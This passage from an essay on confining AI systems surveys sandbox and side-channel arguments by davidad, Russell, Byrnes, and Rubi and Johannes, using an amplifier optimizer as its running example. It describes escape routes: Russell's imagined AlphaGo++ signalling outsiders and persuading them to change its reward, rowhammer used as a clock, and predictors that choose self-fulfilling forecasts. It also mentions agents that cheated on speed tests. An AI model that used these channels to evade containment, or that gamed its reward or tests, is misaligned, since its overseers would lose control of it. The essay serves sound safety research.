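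The two sides disagree more about the apple example than about the principle that data have limits, which Yudkowsky accepts. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit that has no correlation with some quantity carries no information about it. With a wall-clock limit, the amplifier's scores correlate with load, at up to 0.53 bits for a borderline run, so an ideal reasoner would learn something about load from them. If the evaluator meets the independence condition, the correlation is zero and even an ideal reasoner learns nothing about the host's state from the scores.

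Yudkowsky's limit applies to a reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to the simpler ones, a scheme known as Solomonoff induction. Actual learners consider far fewer. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

If a learner can't express $H$, in effect $P(H) = 0$, and the left side stays at zero however much evidence arrives. Fitting a statistical model that represents each score as a smooth function of 20 component values plus independent noise will never reveal that the computer was busy, even after 10,000 timeouts.

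Such a learner can still become confident of something false. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how much its owner values a paperclip. The true value is 12 cents, but the robot considers only values between 25 and 75 cents. The more it observes, the more certain it becomes that the value is 25 cents, the closest value in its range. The amplifier model makes the same kind of mistake when it attributes the effects of a busy computer to large capacitors. The model never represents the host computer, but this error makes the engineer miss some good designs.

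Large networks fall between these extremes. They can express a hypothesis about the host, but training may not find it, particularly if it would improve predictions only slightly. A theorem about ideal reasoners can show what no learner could extract, and a list of expressible hypotheses can show what a particular learner could never represent, but neither shows what a trained sequence predictor has learned.

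### Go and the octopus test

Many people who discuss confining AI treat the board game Go as the safe extreme, because they think a program that only plays Go won't hurt anyone, however strong it becomes. *Side-channels* (2022), a short post by the researcher davidad, gives a reason for this view. A strong Go program can learn by playing against itself, so its inputs contain nothing about human psychology, viruses or chemistry.

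The post turns this into a test of training data. The inputs should be just as likely in a universe where AI came from "octopus minds made of organosilicon where atoms obey the Bohr model". (Niels Bohr's 1913 model has electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits, and physicists have long since replaced it.) Write $U$ for our universe and $O$ for the octopuses'. After seeing data $D$, a reasoner's odds between them are

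$$\frac{P(U \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid U)}{P(D \mid O)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(O)}.$$

If the data pass the test, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds however capable the reasoner is.

Passing is a matter of degree. Even the choice of Go gives a little information about the people who chose it, since octopuses might have chosen another game. A less extreme example, suggested by davidad, is simulated Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of random shapes, which is more useful for engineering but riskier.

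The amplifier does much worse than Go. Its transistor equations rest on the quantum mechanics of electrons in crystals, which the Bohr model doesn't cover. In one common type of transistor, raising the input by about 60 millivolts at room temperature multiplies the current tenfold, and an ideal reasoner could get information about the electron's charge from that figure. The manufacturer's data also include the size of the smallest transistor the factory can make. This reveals something about human industry, since aliens with a different biochemistry would be unlikely to produce the same data.

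This hardly matters for the fixed simulator, because engineers put the transistor equations into it and it makes no inferences from them. For a system that learns, the engineer could get closer to passing by training it on circuits of imaginary components with random properties. The system might learn generally useful ways to search, and a separate fixed simulator could hold the real transistor data. But the scores from real circuits would reveal some of that data to the learning system, so its learning would have to stop before it began work on real circuits.

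The reasoning about Go also doesn't extend to technology in general. Designing a faster processor requires detailed knowledge of existing factories, materials and software, and hardly any of that would be the same in the octopuses' universe. Training sets that are more useful for practical engineering tend to do worse on the test.

Russell is less confident about Go itself. He agrees that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, had a world consisting only of a 361-point board, with no information about its computer or the code that decides who won. But he imagines a far more intelligent "AlphaGo++". It would not assume that the board is the whole world, because that leaves too much unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from. It would experiment to work out how its computer and code operate. It would then try patterns of stones to see whether anyone outside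 could read them, and persuade those people to change its reward so that it always wins.

The two accounts conflict only in part. In pure self-play, AlphaGo++ could learn about its own code, because its opponent is a copy of itself. But any correct computer would produce the same moves, so experiments on the board could not reveal which one was running it. Communication also requires a reply, so if nobody alters the games in response to the patterns, AlphaGo++ receives no evidence that anyone is watching. If its developers study the games and adjust the training, however, their adjustments are inputs that depend on the outside world, and the data no longer pass the test. Developers usually do this, so Russell's scenario is a fair warning about the whole project even if it is wrong about self-play.

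Russell's own remedy addresses the fourth condition by having the system treat the reward signal as a report on how well it has done, not as the thing to maximize. Tampering with the signal then gains nothing and destroys useful information. In the amplifier case, the optimizer would aim for a good circuit and treat a score of zero after a timeout as a missing measurement.

### Arguments about the sandbox

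Besides clean data, davidad's proposal calls for deterministic computation, with no clock, network access or randomness, and with error-correcting memory. The amplifier fails this requirement under a 60-second limit, because the limit acts as a clock, but it can pass with a step limit. Like a mathematical function, a program in such a sandbox gives the same result on any machine that computes it correctly. The program can therefore learn only that the machine running it has at least a certain amount of computing power, and davidad isn't sure it can learn even that.

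One of several objections from readers of *Side-channels* was that deterministic programs can still reveal how a processor is built, because the result of adding up a list depends on how the program divides the work. For example, the numbers $10^{16}$, $1$, $-10^{16}$ and $1$ sum to 2. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $10^{16} + 1$ rounds to $10^{16}$, so a single core that adds from left to right gets 1. If two cores each add half the list, their subtotals are $10^{16}$ and $-10^{16}$, and the total is 0.

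The reader suggested that enough such details might let an AI guess its computer's architecture, and perhaps where to attack it. davidad replied that binary arithmetic is so natural that aliens would probably use it too. The critic answered that every smaller decision, such as how to round or whether to have a negative zero, adds a few bits of information. The critic's argument seems stronger, because determinism hides which of several hosts is running the program but not the design they share. However, a program that always divides its lists in two could produce the same few bits on any hardware, so they are weak evidence about the physical machine.

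Another objection was that hardware can malfunction, for example when cosmic rays flip bits in memory. davidad responded by citing a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimating that training the language model GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. That gives 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults in the whole run. Even if a few occurred, they would be nearly random and so would carry almost no information about the outside world.

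Faults that a program can provoke are more troubling. In an attack called rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. Because the effect depends on the speed of access, one reader proposed using it as a crude clock by counting how many accesses it takes to flip a bit. The reader wasn't sure this would work, but said nobody could rule out something like it on an imperfect processor. The attack requires close control over memory access, which a program may have but a list of 20 component values does not.

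Determinism also takes effort for large neural networks, because graphics processors run many operations at once and their order can vary. According to davidad, a careful laboratory could achieve it without noticeably slowing the computation. Blockchain software already has to be deterministic, since thousands of computers must agree on every result.

All of this concerns only what the system can learn. As davidad acknowledges, the output of a perfectly sealed function can still affect the people who read it.

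### A model with no "me" in it

Steve Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) leaves the trace of the hardware in the data but aims to keep the system from forming the hypothesis that the hardware is its own. The system would learn from something like the whole internet, and its world model could cover computers in detail, but it would have no special entry for itself, its parts or its effects. Byrnes imagines it running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The model might learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that the project is "me", because nothing in the model corresponds to that word. The design would rely for safety on the system being able to describe a machine without identifying it as its own.

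People would use the system by asking for the least improbable scenario in which, for example, somebody finds a cure for cancer within ten years, and then trying the treatment described. Programmers might enforce the separation by labeling some variables as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, and proving that the two never mix. Byrnes points out that this could fail if the program contains a race condition, meaning that its result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The hardware's timing would then leak into the model.

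Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming and soon corrected parts of it. The post first offered any deterministic computation as an example of a self-unaware system, but Byrnes withdrew that example. Another example was an infinitely powerful computer searching for the program that best predicts the internet. Byrnes conceded that even if the search was self-unaware, the program it found might not be.

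One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought nobody had any idea how to build one and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware. Another suggested that removing every feedback loop that carries information about the system would be enough, but doubted that anyone could do it. This commenter had worked for a company that stripped personal details from customer data to meet a legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Byrnes replied that the proposal blocks self-knowledge inside the program, so it doesn't depend on cleaning the data and is more like a computer security problem.

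Another comment pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge but still produces creatures that preserve themselves and gather resources. This is the strongest objection in the case of an amplifier search on real hardware, because selection works without any concept of self.

The proposed separation would also miss the learned simulator's number for load. The network derives that number from scores, which are ordinary training data, so no programmer would label it as self-knowledge. Byrnes doesn't claim that the proposal covers such systems. It is meant for a predictor, and Byrnes considered it incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. An optimizer that proposes amplifiers and receives their scores learns this way.

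Later in 2019, Byrnes replaced the proposal with another post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and still described the new post as brainstorming. An update to that post says that Byrnes is no longer excited about this direction.

### Predictors that ignore their own effects

A system could model its hardware accurately and still make no plans that use it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes discuss oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own predictions when choosing what to predict. Such an oracle may even have a model of the computer it runs on, provided that it doesn't connect that computer with the prediction it is making.

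Their main example is a widely trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise. A forecast of a fall would also come true, because people would sell. An oracle trained for accuracy could learn to choose between the two forecasts, and might favour whichever makes the world easier to predict.

The same thing could happen with amplifiers. Suppose the engineer uses the sequence predictor to schedule simulations, and gives low priority to any design it predicts will time out. One design takes about 50 seconds at normal priority and 75 at low priority. If the predictor forecasts success, the design runs at normal priority and finishes 90% of the time. If it forecasts a timeout, the design runs at low priority and times out 99% of the time. A predictor that accounted for its own influence and optimized only for accuracy would forecast the timeout,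 and the engineer would lose a good design.

Training on old records doesn't determine which kind of predictor results. The engineer hadn't used any forecasts when the records were made, so none of them shows a forecast affecting a run. A predictor that ignores its influence and one that exploits it fit those records equally well. This is the underspecification in the title. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle blind to all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and say nobody currently knows how to make it more likely.

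Rubi and Johannes are more hopeful about myopia, treating each prediction in isolation. A myopic predictor would not make one forecast less accurate to make later ones easier, just as a planner that considers only the next score doesn't try to keep the processor cool. They find it plausible that many training methods produce myopia by default, though they can't guarantee it. Myopia would not help with the scheduler, where a single forecast already influences its own outcome.

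Hiding some forecasts would keep them from affecting the results. In a proposal that Rubi and Johannes discuss, the system randomly withholds a small share of its predictions until the outcome is known, and learns only from those. The engineer could run the withheld cases at normal priority. Rubi and Johannes warn that information can still leak if people ask the same question again in other words. A scheduler that receives forecasts for a hundred nearly identical amplifiers would have this problem, because the forecast for one amplifier would hint at the withheld forecast for another.

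They also consider removing the system's knowledge of its own existence, as Byrnes wanted. That would take either very good tools for finding and deleting the relevant part of a network, or training data that contain no hint of the system's existence. Even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a hint. Data only about amplifiers come much closer to meeting this requirement than internet data, if somebody removes the comments and file paths.

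### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Most of these positions rest on argument. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a narrow model, trained only on design data, encodes facts about its own execution. The agents that cheated on speed tests were general language models, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a narrow model encodes such facts.

The amplifier would be enough for a first attempt. An engineer could train the learned simulator on scores from a host whose load varies, and keep a separate record of the load that the network never receives. A simple classifier would then predict the load from the network's hidden numbers. If the network's only evidence of the load is one earlier result for the borderline design, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. For a second network, trained on scores from a step limit, the classifier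 should be right about 50% of the time, and higher accuracy would suggest a leak the engineer had missed.

A good guess would not prove much by itself, because recent timeouts are among the network's inputs and even an untrained network might pass them along without using them. The engineer should therefore also keep the inputs fixed and set the hidden numbers directly to the values they usually have when the host is busy. If the network then predicted more timeouts, it would be using those numbers as an estimate of load. If the optimizer also began to spread its heavy designs over more batches, it would be taking its own computer into account when planning.
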